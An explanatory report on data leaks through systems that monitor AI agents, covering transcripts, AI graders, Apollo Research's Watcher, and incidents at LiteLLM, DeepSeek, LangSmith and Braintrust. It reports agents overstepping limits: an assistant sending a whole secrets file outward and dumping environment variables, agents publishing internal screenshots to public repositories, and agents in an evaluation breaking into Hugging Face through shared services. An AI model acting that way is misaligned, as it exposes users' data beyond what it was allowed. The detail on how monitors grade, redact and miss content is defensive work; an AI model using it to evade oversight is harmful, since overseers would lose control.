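# Data leaks through the systems that monitor AI agents

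## What monitors of AI agents record, and why the record is sensitive

An AI agent is an AI model that works on tasks in several steps, using tools to run commands, read files or call web services. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search internal documents. An agent can also delete the wrong database or post a private file on a public site, so organisations record what their agents read, write and do, and check the record for harmful or unauthorised actions. The record consists largely of the material the agent worked with, which may include source code, customer data or passwords, so the monitoring system holds another copy of much of the data that could leak.

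### One coding session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why an automated test of her program has started failing. The agent runs the test and gets an error because GitLab, the service that stores the company's code, refused the connection. According to the project's notes, the access token for GitLab (a long random string that works like a password) is in a file called .env, where developers commonly keep settings and credentials. The agent opens the file, tries the token on GitLab and reports that it expired last week.

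A tool call is one request by the agent to use a tool, including the arguments and the result. When the agent opened .env, the argument was the file's name and the result was the file's text. The transcript is the full record of the session, including the developer's question, the agent's replies, any visible reasoning, and every tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines "transcript" in nearly the same way for its own tests of agents, and treats "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

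People who run large computer systems use "trace" more narrowly. Telemetry is data that a running system automatically sends out about its own activity, and a trace is telemetry that links the steps of one task in order, each with its own fields. Lee (2026), in *Securing AI Agents*, gives an example from a customer-support agent. It includes the tool's name, the outcome, how long the call took (340 milliseconds), the user's role and a note that a filter masked some personal data, but not the document that the agent fetched. These fields are metadata, which describes the activity, while the document would be content. Telemetry can also include content, so a record's name is a poor guide to how sensitive it is.

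A monitor is anything that examines an agent's activity to flag or block it. The simplest is a pattern rule, which might flag every command that contains the string ".env". A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to return a score or a category. An AI grader is a language model instructed to read some or all of a transcript and judge it. A human reviewer usually comes last and reads the few sessions that another monitor has flagged. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), an account of how the company's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a security evaluation, describes most of these in use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. Other models read agents' reasoning and actions, and their most severe alerts page staff at any hour.

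Monitoring tasks that take more judgement require more text. A rule can work from the command alone, but a grader deciding whether it was reasonable for the agent to open a .env file needs the developer's question, the project's notes and a record of what the agent did afterwards with the token in that file. A person reviewing the alert will want the same material.

### How passwords get into a transcript

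The agent in this session needed only the GitLab token, but the file-reading tool returned all of .env. The transcript therefore also holds the lines around the token, which perhaps include the production database password and a key for the payment provider. The developer never typed those secrets and the agent never used them. The program around the model normally appends each tool result to the text it sends to the model on the next turn, so the secrets stay in the session and go to the model's provider and to every monitor that receives the transcript. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction to leave secrets alone "a preference, not enforcement", so giving the agent one provides only limited protection.

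Secrets can also enter the record through command output. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a session in which the agent ran a command that lists the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained a live key for a cloud AI service as a fallback value, so the key went into the transcript and persisted across later turns. Diagnostic output of this kind may be the main route in some settings. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Of the 1,371 credential problems it reports in 437 skills, 1,007 (73.5%) involved console logs, debug output or responses from web services.

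How often secrets turn up depends on whose sessions are counted. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched all 45 agent transcripts on one Intel developer's workstation and found credential-like strings in 1,326 of 102,233 records, spread over 16 sessions. Of those records, 44 were human prompts, 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments to tools, because the agent repeated secrets in its replies and passed them into commands. The 208 high-confidence matches came from only five distinct tokens, each appearing about forty times on average. The search also counted anything that looked like a password assignment, so some of the 1,326 records are probably harmless. One developer using one product is also a poor guide to rates elsewhere.

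The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), drawn from 230,935 sessions of security agents, shows users leaking sensitive data themselves. The main leak is a whole .env file that the user pastes into the prompt, with a short instruction to continue from the failed run.

Agents also keep their own files. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. The security vendor Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of that file on GitHub and 2,539 secrets in them, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. The secrets came from about 2% of the repositories. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts that developers had published with their code.

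TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, from November 2026, describes a case that closely resembles the invented session above. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a GitLab token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it instead fetched all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, which often include passwords). It then wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

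The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that observed the sessions. NordLayer therefore has an interest in the story, and TechRadar cites no independent check, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to make the story believable. NordLayer can quote the assistant's confession word for word, so AI Scout captured at least part of the text of a session full of live passwords. TechRadar does not report how much AI Scout kept.

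### Why a monitor is a likely leak

Monitoring systems have leaked in practice, and four properties make that unsurprising even where the software has no bugs.

A monitor receives more data than any single user. An engineer can open her team's code and the payroll office can open its own files, but a monitor that covers the agents of both receives text from both. In the NordLayer case, the task called for access to GitLab, but anyone who could read the resulting transcripts could also have copied a token for the human resources system.

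A monitoring system has a permitted route out of the network. Companies that handle sensitive work commonly block most outgoing connections but make an exception for telemetry so that alerts can get out. The data usually goes to a collector, a program that receives telemetry, may filter it, and forwards it to storage, often in another company's cloud. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out through shared internal services that had onward connections. Those services were not monitors, but agents could use a collector in the same way if they can reach it and it can reach the outside. Pillar Security's *Data Exfiltration via Monitoring / Telemetry*, an entry in the vendor's catalogue of risks, lists the abuse of telemetry endpoints to steal data, though its example is generic and names no victim.

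A monitoring system gathers many people's data in one store. Organisations buy one largely for this reason. In TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*, a NordLayer executive argues that organisations need telemetry that brings all use of AI, "sanctioned or not, into one platform". Central records make it easier to follow an incident across systems, but they also mean that one stolen login gives access to everything. In Lee's example, a support agent fetches a customer's record to answer a billing question, and an old notes field in the record contains a full card number. The agent never uses the number, but anyone with access to the logs can now search for it.

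Finally, few people seem to look at what a monitor sends, though the evidence for this is thin. Lee asserts that most teams watch the agent's answers and permissions but overlook verbose logs that copy sensitive data into less trusted systems. He offers no survey, and his article centers on a logging company's product. His claim is still plausible, because the staff who would notice strange traffic tend to regard the monitoring system as one of their own tools.

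### The confinement problem

A general form of this problem long predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. Access controls can keep the service away from files that the customer has not granted, but they can't stop it from passing the data it was given to the service's owner. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. Lampson points out that a customer can see evidence of a faulty service in its wrong answers, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

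Lampson lists several ways a service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner. It can remember the data until the owner calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, send a message, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can measure. It can also encode the data in the amount of the bill, which nobody can forbid because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson says that restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. With 1,024 permitted amounts, for instance, one bill carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A random key of 40 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so leaking it would take at least 24 bills, or only one if the service may add a free-text note.

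A monitor of agents is in the same position as Lampson's service, and its alerts, traces and dashboards can leak a customer's data just as the service's bill can. Lampson's safest rule is that a confined program should call no other program, but he thought this impractical for most programs, and it would prevent a monitor from raising an alarm. He proposes instead that the customer determine what goes into the permitted outputs, much as a buyer issues a purchase order with the price already on it and the vendor can only accept or refuse. If a confined program calls one that the customer does not trust, he says, the called program must be confined too. For a monitor, this applies to the collector, the AI grader and the vendor's storage.

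Lampson was thinking of a service that might leak data deliberately. A monitor will more often leak by accident, because its designers put more in the record than the reader needed. Accidental leaks are easier to prevent because they go out through ordinary output, such as log lines, rather than covert channels. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who held that a system can close storage and ordinary output channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels, such as timing, reduces performance by an unreasonable amount.

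### The growth of monitoring, and the cost of sending less

The amount of data at stake is growing, partly because at least one leading AI company has concluded that it monitored too little. OpenAI's August 2026 report sets a goal of monitoring the reasoning of the company's models on "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". Earlier efforts had concentrated on its internal coding agents. The programme now also covers training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and the monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, sabotage and data exfiltration. OpenAI says that it is putting significantly more computing power into this kind of monitoring. It also says that the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which helps explain the expansion, although the company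 is judging its own product in retrospect. An agent's reasoning may repeat whatever the agent has just read, so wider monitoring creates more copies of secrets even as it improves the chances of catching a theft.

Sending the monitor less data protects secrets, since a password that never enters the record cannot leak from it, but it may also worsen detection. In one session, an agent might read the configuration file and use the GitLab token to log in to GitLab, as instructed. In another, it might read the same file and post the contents to a stranger's server. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) prints sample system logs of such a theft, in which a program opens a credentials file, reads 412 bytes, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes. A record of only tool names, sizes and outcomes would look much the same for the theft and the honest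 login. Adding the destination would distinguish them, but could reveal a customer or a confidential project. Adding the text that the agent sent would show conclusively which session was the theft, but would also put the key in the record.

Lee believes that metadata is enough to answer most operational questions, but did not test how many attacks a monitor would miss if it relied on metadata alone. Khan and K S built a record of their 45 sessions that stored no content, and they found no credentials when they searched it. They used the record to check whether agents had tested their own edits, not to detect theft. The loss in detection probably depends on the type of harm. The deletion of a production database is visible in the command itself, while a theft disguised as routine traffic may be visible only in the text.

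## Tracing where the observed data goes

An organisation can't judge how much its monitor should receive until it knows where the present records go. To find out, it can list every component that receives observed data, starting with the program that records the session, and answer five questions about each:

- What does it get?
- Who runs it?
- Who can read what it holds?
- How long does it keep the data?
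- Where does it send the data next?

Each answer to the last question may add a component to the list. The list is complete when every branch ends in a store that passes nothing on or at an outside company, where the answers have to come from a contract. Following one value, such as a password, all the way through helps because an entry like "session data" can hide that one component gets the whole transcript and another gets only the commands.

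### What Watcher records

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, also develops Watcher, a monitoring product for coding agents. The company introduced Watcher in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), arguing that people cannot review by hand everything that hundreds of agents do. Customers can let Apollo host the server or run it themselves, and the public documentation for the self-hosted version answers most of the five questions.

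Watcher's client program runs on each developer's machine and connects to Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. *Security*, Apollo Research's documentation page for compliance reviewers, lists what Watcher records: the full conversation, including the system prompt, the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results, along with timestamps and the developer's identity. Watcher does not record the screen or keystrokes. Apollo warns that transcripts can contain "any secrets the agent encountered".

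Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why last night's orders are missing from a report. The agent opens the project's .env file, finds the production database password, and runs a MySQL command with the password directly after the -p option. The transcript now contains the password twice, in the result of reading the file and in the command's arguments.

The first extra copy is on the developer's own machine, in a small local database where Watcher stores the inputs of tool calls, including the MySQL command. Watcher does not save the whole conversation again, because Claude Code already keeps a transcript file on the machine and, according to Apollo Research's *Client*, Watcher refers to that file when it retries an upload. The database remains after Watcher is uninstalled, until someone deletes the folder. Administrators can let developers exclude a directory from uploading and AI grading,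 but the database still keeps Watcher's decisions about commands in that directory, along with the commands themselves.

The client uploads the conversation to the organisation's server after tool calls and at the end of each agent turn. If a tool result exceeds 100,000 characters, the server keeps the first 75,000 and the last 25,000. A .env file is far shorter than that, so the server stores all of it in its Postgres database.

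Several other programs run on the server, and the list should include all of them. Apollo Research's *Deployment example* names six components: the web dashboard (called the Analyzer), the API that other programs talk to, the database, a setup container, a worker that deletes old content, and a scheduler for grading. That document omits the operation worker, which, according to Apollo Research, always runs in the standard installation. The operation worker holds the database login and the keys for the AI providers, sends session content to those providers, and can post to Slack. An organisation that copied the published list would miss one of the most important components, so it should compare any such list with what is running. The scheduler reads no session content, but it does hold a database login, and Apollo rightly tells customers to include it when they inventory credentials.

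### The route to the outside models

Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* describes two kinds of grading. Blocking review grades a tool call before it runs, while trailing review grades the session as it develops and after it ends.

Blocking review starts with pattern rules and per-tool settings, which approve many routine commands without using an AI model. If these do not decide a call, the organisation's server sends it to Triage, a fast, cheap grader that uses OpenAI's gpt-6-luna by default. Triage can only approve calls, and any it does not approve go to Gateway review, which uses Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7 by default and scores each call from 1 to 10. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, Watcher then allows the call, denies it or asks the developer.

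According to Apollo Research's *Organization settings*, these two graders see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls with their arguments, but not the tools' output. So if the agent only opens .env, blocking review does not send the password to anyone. If the agent types the password into the MySQL command, blocking review sends it to OpenAI, and also to Anthropic unless Triage approves the command. Requests about later commands include the earlier conversation, so Watcher can send the password again each time it grades another command.

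Trailing review sends more data. Its most thorough part, Deep Review, reads the stored transcript once a session has been quiet for an hour, if Gateway review scored any tool call 7 or higher. By default, it uses OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra. Apollo Research lists tool results among the material that grading sends to providers. Blocking review leaves them out, so Deep Review presumably sends them. In that case, OpenAI would also receive the rest of the .env file, including any payment key the agent never used. If OpenAI's model refuses the review because of its content filter, Watcher retries once with an Anthropic model.

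Session summaries, which are easier to overlook, can send session data to OpenAI even when rules approve every command without grading it. Most summaries reuse the text that Triage already sent. But if no Triage call reached a session, Watcher writes the first summary from the stored transcript 15 minutes after the session starts. It does the same for a session that has been idle for 12 hours if the last summary missed some activity. These summaries also go through gpt-6-luna, and their scheduler is switched on in new installations.

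A developer can also request a Deep Review of her own session, and so can anyone with a particular grading permission. Apollo Research notes that requesting a review does not require permission to read the session's content. A colleague who is not allowed to open the transcript can therefore cause Watcher to send it to an outside company.

### Explanations and alerts

The graders return text as well as numbers. Apollo Research's *Graders* says a grade can include a written explanation, a summary and the grading model's reasoning. An explanation of why the MySQL command was risky may well quote the command. Watcher treats explanations as "findings", which have their own access permission, and Apollo Research's glossary, *Concepts*, warns that findings can quote the transcript. Users with the default org-viewer role can read everyone's findings but need approval to read most of other people's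 transcripts, so they could see a password quoted in a finding without having access to the transcript itself.

If an administrator has connected Slack, Watcher sends an alert when a score reaches the organisation's threshold, which is 7 by default. If Gateway review gave the MySQL command an 8, the alert would contain the grader's summary, the score, a link to the Analyzer, and the command with its working directory. Before sending the alert, Watcher replaces credentials in common formats, such as provider API keys, passwords in web addresses, private keys, and values assigned to variables whose names suggest a secret. A password typed straight after -p fits none of the formats that Apollo Research names, so it could appear in the Slack channel. Watcher does not check whether the channel's members are allowed to read the session. It also stores the alert's title and summary in its own database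 without replacing any credentials in them.

### Counting the copies

The table follows the password through this session, on the assumption that a Deep Review ran and that the organisation backs up its database.

| Place | What it gets | Who runs it | Who can read it | How long it stays | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher's database on the developer's machine | The command with the password | The organisation | The developer and programs running under her account | Can outlast uninstalling Watcher | The organisation's server |
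| Transcript in the server's database | The whole .env file and the command | The organisation | The developer, admins, holders of database logins; org-viewers if Watcher flagged the command | Indefinitely by default | OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack, backups |
| OpenAI (Triage, summaries, Deep Review) | The command, and probably the whole file | OpenAI | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Scores and text return to the server |
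| Anthropic (Gateway review) | The command | Anthropic | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Scores and text return to the server |
| Grades and saved alert text in the server's database | Possibly a quotation | The organisation | Includes staff who cannot open the transcript | Indefinitely, even after deletion of the session's content | Slack, backups |
| Slack channel | The command, with common credential formats replaced | Slack | Everyone in the channel | Depends on the Slack workspace | Members' phones and connected apps |
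| Database backups | Everything in the server's database | The organisation | Anyone who can open the backup | The organisation's own policy | Off-site storage, if any |

Monitoring can put the password in seven places, three of them at outside companies. The number of copies can be higher, because each nightly backup adds another. The grades and Slack may not contain the password, because a grader may describe a command without quoting it, and Slack receives only what the replacements miss.

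The password was already in the .env file and in Claude Code's own transcript. Anthropic also had it, because Claude Code sends tool results to its model. Gateway review therefore sends it to Anthropic again, though perhaps under a different account and different terms. OpenAI and Slack are new recipients. If the team used Codex instead, OpenAI would already have the password and Anthropic would be a new recipient, so the inventory should also record where the data goes without the monitor.

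How the agent writes a command also affects which systems receive the password. If it had used a variable's name and let the shell fill in the password, the tool call's argument would not have contained the password, and the local database and the blocking graders would have received only the variable's name. The contents of .env would still have reached the server's transcript, the backups and probably OpenAI.

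### What deletion removes

By default, Watcher keeps session content indefinitely. An administrator can delete the content of one session, or set a period of 7 to 365 days after which Watcher deletes the content of inactive sessions.

Suppose the developer notices the password and an administrator deletes that session's content. According to Apollo Research, Watcher then removes the messages, the tool-call records, and the blocking-review decisions and grades linked to them. It keeps the grades from trailing review with their explanations and summaries, the original alert text, and a record of each tool call's ID, time, decision and scores. The deletion does not remove copies on the developer's machine, at outside companies or in existing backups. Of the seven places in the table, it reliably clears only the stored transcript, and a later full upload of the same session can restore that.

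An organisation can change a leaked password, which makes every copy useless at once. If the agent had read a customer's medical record instead, the organisation would have had to track down each copy.

### The heartbeat and the access log

Watcher also produces records without session content. While a user is signed in, the client sends the organisation's server a heartbeat every 15 minutes, a short status report confirming that monitoring is working. It contains an installation ID, the time, the client's version, and details such as whether grading is switched on and how many uploads are waiting. It holds no prompts, file paths or tool names. The server deletes heartbeats older than eight days, except for the ten most recent of these from each machine. A heartbeat also includes when the machine last started, and on a Mac the client sends an extra one when the machine goes to sleep or wakes.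 A manager could use these times to estimate someone's working hours, so the inventory should treat the heartbeat as personal data.

When the client observes a tool call but does not grade it, Watcher keeps the tool's name, the time and the reason, but not the input or output.

Watcher's access log, which is on by default, records the reader and the session whenever someone uses the Analyzer or the API to read another person's session. It also records searches, deletions and requests for temporary access, but no session content. According to Apollo Research's *Operations*, requests still go through when Watcher fails to write to the log, so a full disk could leave gaps. The API writes the log entries, so reading the database directly, opening a backup or reading the Slack channel probably isn't logged.

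### "Self-hosted" does not mean that nothing leaves

According to Apollo Research's documentation, the self-hosted Watcher server sends Apollo no usage analytics, error reports or other telemetry. This promise is valuable because it removes Apollo from the list of companies that hold transcripts.

"Self-hosted" means that the customer runs the server and the database, and "does not phone home" refers only to what Apollo receives. The standard configuration still sends session content outside the organisation, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo discloses this in its list of outbound connections, which also includes Slack and, in one of the two sign-in modes, WorkOS, a company that handles logins. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, an overview for customers, mentions that Apollo can manage the WorkOS sign-in for them. In that case, Apollo may learn who uses the system without receiving any transcripts.

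An organisation could avoid sending observed data to the AI companies by running the graders on its own hardware. In *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo Research offers to integrate self-hosted models for enterprise customers. But it tests and recommends only the default models, and cautions that others may impair the monitors' performance.

The inventory also goes out of date. The customer overview still lists Anthropic and Google as the providers that the default graders require, but the current documentation lists OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo updates the graders with new releases, so a routine upgrade can change which companies receive source code. Someone should check the inventory again before each upgrade.

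All of this is Apollo's own description of its product. Most of the awkward details above also come from Apollo's pages, which is a good reason to take the rest seriously. A customer can verify some of it, for instance by recording the server's outgoing connections for a week to see whether it contacts anyone not on the list.

### Places that the map is likely to miss

An inventory that starts from the vendor's diagram will cover the main route from the client to the server and the graders. It is more likely to miss side routes that someone built for convenience or repair.

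Error reports and logs can also leak data, because a program that fails while handling a request may write part of the request into its log. The Watcher server sends no error reports to Apollo, but the client keeps logs on the developer's machine, and the command that prints them does not redact anything. A developer who pastes the output into a support ticket may therefore expose that data to anyone who can read the ticket.

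Debug bundles can also expose secrets. Watcher has separate commands for gathering diagnostic files from a developer's machine and from the server. Neither collects session content, but Apollo Research describes the removal of secrets as best effort and asks users to review every file before sharing it. When the client's local database is damaged, Watcher also copies the damaged file before rebuilding the database. Apollo Research notes that this copy can contain text the database had already deleted. The client keeps up to three such copies and, while running, deletes any that are more than 30 days old.

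People overlook chat alerts because the access rules for transcripts do not apply to them. An organisation can turn on a setting that stops admins from reading other people's transcripts without approval, but this does not change the Slack alerts. A separate setting omits session summaries and raw commands from the alerts, but the remaining findings can still include quotes from the transcript.

A different team often manages backups. Watcher does not schedule any, so the organisation's database staff may already be backing up its database along with all the others, under a retention period chosen without passwords in mind. Restoring a backup from last month will also restore any sessions that an administrator has deleted since then.

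Derived text can contain the original data even when the inventory lists it only as a "score" or a "summary". In Watcher, for example, a grade can hold the entire input. If the server grades a command but never receives the record of the final decision, it keeps what Apollo Research calls an unlinked grade, which contains the messages sent to the grader. Some unlinked grades have no reference to a session, so deleting the session does not remove them. Without a retention period they stay indefinitely, and Apollo warns that they can add several gigabytes a week in a busy organisation.

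The platform the agent runs on may keep a record separate from the monitor's. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers building agents on the company's platform, describes a dashboard that shows the recorded inputs and outputs of each step. Tracing is on by default for new sessions.

Finally, a monitoring product may collect statistics about its own use. Watcher's self-hosted server sends none to its developer, but other vendors do collect them from self-hosted software. Quor's *Data processing* promises "complete data isolation" for an AI product that processes a company's documents on its own infrastructure, but says that anonymous telemetry is on unless the customer turns it off during installation. "Anonymous" usually means that the statistics do not name the user. A buyer would still need the list of fields to know whether the statistics include a file name, a search term or an error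 message.

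## How monitoring systems have leaked

Monitoring systems have leaked data through programming errors, databases without passwords, stolen logins, and agents that showed reviewers their work in careless ways. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that have no known victims. A company can often confirm an exposure, in which the wrong people could have read the data, but not a theft, in which somebody took it, because copying a log leaves the original in place.

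Most known cases involve debugging logs, code review or general security software. Few involve a product designed to catch misbehaving agents, but the other tools handle the same kinds of data, and companies that monitor their agents often use them to do it.

### Logging errors

Some organisations send all their requests to AI models through a gateway, a program that can check each request and track its cost. One gateway, LiteLLM, lets customers write their own guardrails, which are safety checks on requests or replies, and logs the outcome of each check. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, those logs could include working credentials.

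The credentials came from the request's headers, the lines of technical information sent with its text. The Authorization header usually holds an API key, a program's equivalent of a password. LiteLLM needed the headers to handle the request, so it kept them in an internal field that was not meant to be logged. A customer's guardrail only needed to return a short result, but it could return the entire request, including that field, and LiteLLM logged whatever it returned.

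A leak required three conditions:

1. A custom guardrail returned the full request, or another object that contained the field with the headers.
2. LiteLLM logged the guardrail's response in the standard way.
3. Somebody had access to the resulting logs or traces.

Standard logging runs during normal operation and people read almost every log, so in practice whether data leaked depended on how a customer had written the guardrail. A programmer could easily write one that leaked data without noticing, because the gateway kept handling requests as usual.

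The keys could appear mainly in the spend logs, where administrators see what each request cost, and in the traces that LiteLLM sends to a customer's telemetry system. Anyone with access to that system could read the traces, so an engineer investigating slow requests could have found a colleague's API key. Any other tool that received the same guardrail data could also receive the keys.

LiteLLM confirms the bug but reports no theft and does not estimate how many customers met all three conditions. It lists the duration as unknown, so customers have to check their own guardrails and old logs. Version 1.82.3 fixes the bug, but upgrading does not remove keys from existing logs. LiteLLM therefore also tells customers to replace any credentials that may have appeared there and to restrict who can read the logs.

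LiteLLM attributes the bug to code that prepared guardrail responses for logging without removing the internal data. A closed schema, which permits only a fixed list of fields and no free text, would have been safer. If the log had accepted only the guardrail's name, its result and the time it took, a poorly written guardrail could not have added the headers.

### Open and breached stores

A store of logs can leak even if every program that writes to it works correctly. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a log database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. They found it within minutes by checking about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses for open network ports that websites don't normally use. Two of these ports led to the database.

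One table in an exposed DeepSeek database held over a million log entries, dated from 6 January 2025 onwards. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of the company's internal systems. Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposure, and DeepSeek promptly secured the database.

The exposure is well established because Wiz's researchers opened the database and described its contents. It is unknown whether anyone else had copied the data. Wiz also warned that, depending on the server's configuration, an attacker might have been able to read passwords and other files from it, but the researchers did not try this. Fortune (2025) relied on Wiz for its report of the discovery, so its article is not independent confirmation.

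DeepSeek's database held the company's own operational logs, and from Wiz's account the failure seems to have been simple. A password would have stopped casual visitors, and keeping the database off the public internet would have stopped most others. Wiz reasonably concludes that basic mistakes like this are a more immediate danger to AI companies than exotic attacks.

LangSmith, a LangChain service where developers store and inspect traces of their AI applications, had a flaw that let attackers steal users' logins. Miggo Security, which found the flaw, says LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day. According to *CVE-2026-25750* in Debian's list of security flaws, a logged-in user who clicked a specially made link would send a login token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then do anything the user could do in that workspace, which would normally include reading traces.

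Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed the cloud version of LangSmith by 15 December and released a patch for self-hosted installations on 20 December. Self-hosted customers remained vulnerable until they installed the patch. Miggo describes the theft of tokens as potential, so this was not a known breach.

Attackers gained access to an Amazon Web Services cloud account belonging to Braintrust, whose platform tests and monitors AI applications. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day. Braintrust said the account had probably given the attackers access to keys that customers use to call AI models.

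A monitoring platform has a good reason to hold its customers' AI provider keys, because it needs to call a model to grade an application's output. Watcher's operation worker holds them for the same reason. A thief can use the keys to run models at the customer's expense, and to the AI provider the requests will look like the customer's own.

Braintrust had confirmed that the incident affected one customer, according to the company notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026). It was still investigating suspicious spikes in AI model use reported by three others. It had found no wider exposure so far, but warned every administrator whose organisation had stored provider keys on the platform. Neither SecurityWeek nor Paganini reports how the attackers got into the AWS account, or that they took any transcripts.

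Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that the platform probably held keys belonging to several well-known technology companies. This is a guess, and it does not show that anyone took the keys. He also pointed out that companies give credentials to the AI monitoring tools they adopt, so one breach at a vendor can affect dozens of accounts elsewhere.

Braintrust locked the AWS account, replaced its own internal secrets and told customers to replace their provider keys. It also planned to show when each key had last changed and who had changed it. This information would help customers confirm that a replacement had worked, but would not have prevented the theft. Customers could have limited their losses by giving Braintrust a separate key with a low spending limit. Any unexpected use of that key would also have identified Braintrust as the likely source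 of the leak.

### Evidence prepared for human reviewers

Human reviewers need to see what an agent did, and in many companies the agent prepares the evidence. For example, if a developer asks an agent to fix the layout of a web page, her colleagues will want before-and-after screenshots. They look at these in a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval on GitHub, where many companies store their code.

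In September 2026, the security vendor Glow reported that agents had been posting such screenshots publicly. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, found in more than 900 code repositories. The reviewers were checking software rather than looking for misconduct, but a similar leak could happen whenever an agent has to give evidence to the person who checks its work.

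The cause was that GitHub's command-line tool, which agents usually use, had no way to attach an image to a pull request, although people can do so on GitHub's website. Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code and Anthropic's Opus 5 model on a version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not display images from the private repository to reviewers, so it created a new public repository and put the screenshots there. This let reviewers see the screenshots, but it also let anyone on the internet download them.

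The real images were more sensitive. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of billing records for a utility company. Screenshots from a financial services firm showed its internal treasury system and a withdrawal screen for a named client. The firm had also exposed two recorded walkthroughs of its system for moving money.

In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began publishing screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to follow on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. The method began as one agent's bad solution, and apparently no one in security approved it.

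About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent had found the tool on its own. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the screenshots were uploaded in the remaining cases.

Ordinary security checks missed the images. In 93% of cases, they were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where an audit of the company's GitHub account would not have found them. Some images were attached to software releases, so the ordinary list of files looked empty. Glow warns that scanners generally read text rather than pixels, so they would miss a password visible in a screenshot.

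Glow confirms that the images were public, but not that outsiders downloaded them. According to Mynavi News, Glow has not explained how it found or counted the images. It also withheld the organisations' names, which makes the totals hard to check. Glow sells security software for the computers these agents run on. Its explanation of the cause is more convincing than its totals, because anyone can repeat the Minesweeper experiment.

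News reports disagree about whether GitHub has fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes the missing attachment feature as a current limitation. Mynavi News reports that GitHub added an attachment option to version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool on 1 September, four weeks before Glow published. The option requires write access to the repository and is unavailable in older copies of the tool and on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves. An agent that has saved the old method as a skill may also keep using it.

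Researchers at Glow, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), recommend that security teams, rather than individual developers, decide whether agents may work unattended. That would help if somebody reads the agent's request before approving it. Giving the agent credentials that cannot create public repositories, along with a private place to put images, would be more dependable. The agents in these cases had a legitimate task and no approved way to finish it, so a ban alone might have led them to try another website.

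### Telemetry sent to an outsider's address

Monitoring software normally sends telemetry to an address the organisation has chosen. An outsider who can change that address can receive the data without needing a stolen password.

LangSmith's software library had a flaw of this kind, separate from the one that exposed login tokens. Developers add the library to their applications to record traces. When one program calls another, it can attach a header that identifies the current trace, so the steps in both programs appear together. GCVE's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that this header could also contain an address where trace data should be sent. The library accepted the address even when the header came from an outsider.

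An attacker could therefore include the address of their own server in an ordinary request to an affected application, and the library would send trace data to that server. Even a trace of the attacker's own request might contain material the application would never show to a user, such as its hidden instructions or the internal documents it had consulted. GCVE's entry, published in February 2026, describes what an attacker could do, so it is evidence only of possible exposure.

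An application should take the address for its telemetry from settings that only administrators can change, and ignore any address that arrives with a request. A firewall that lets the application contact only the approved collector provides a second defence.

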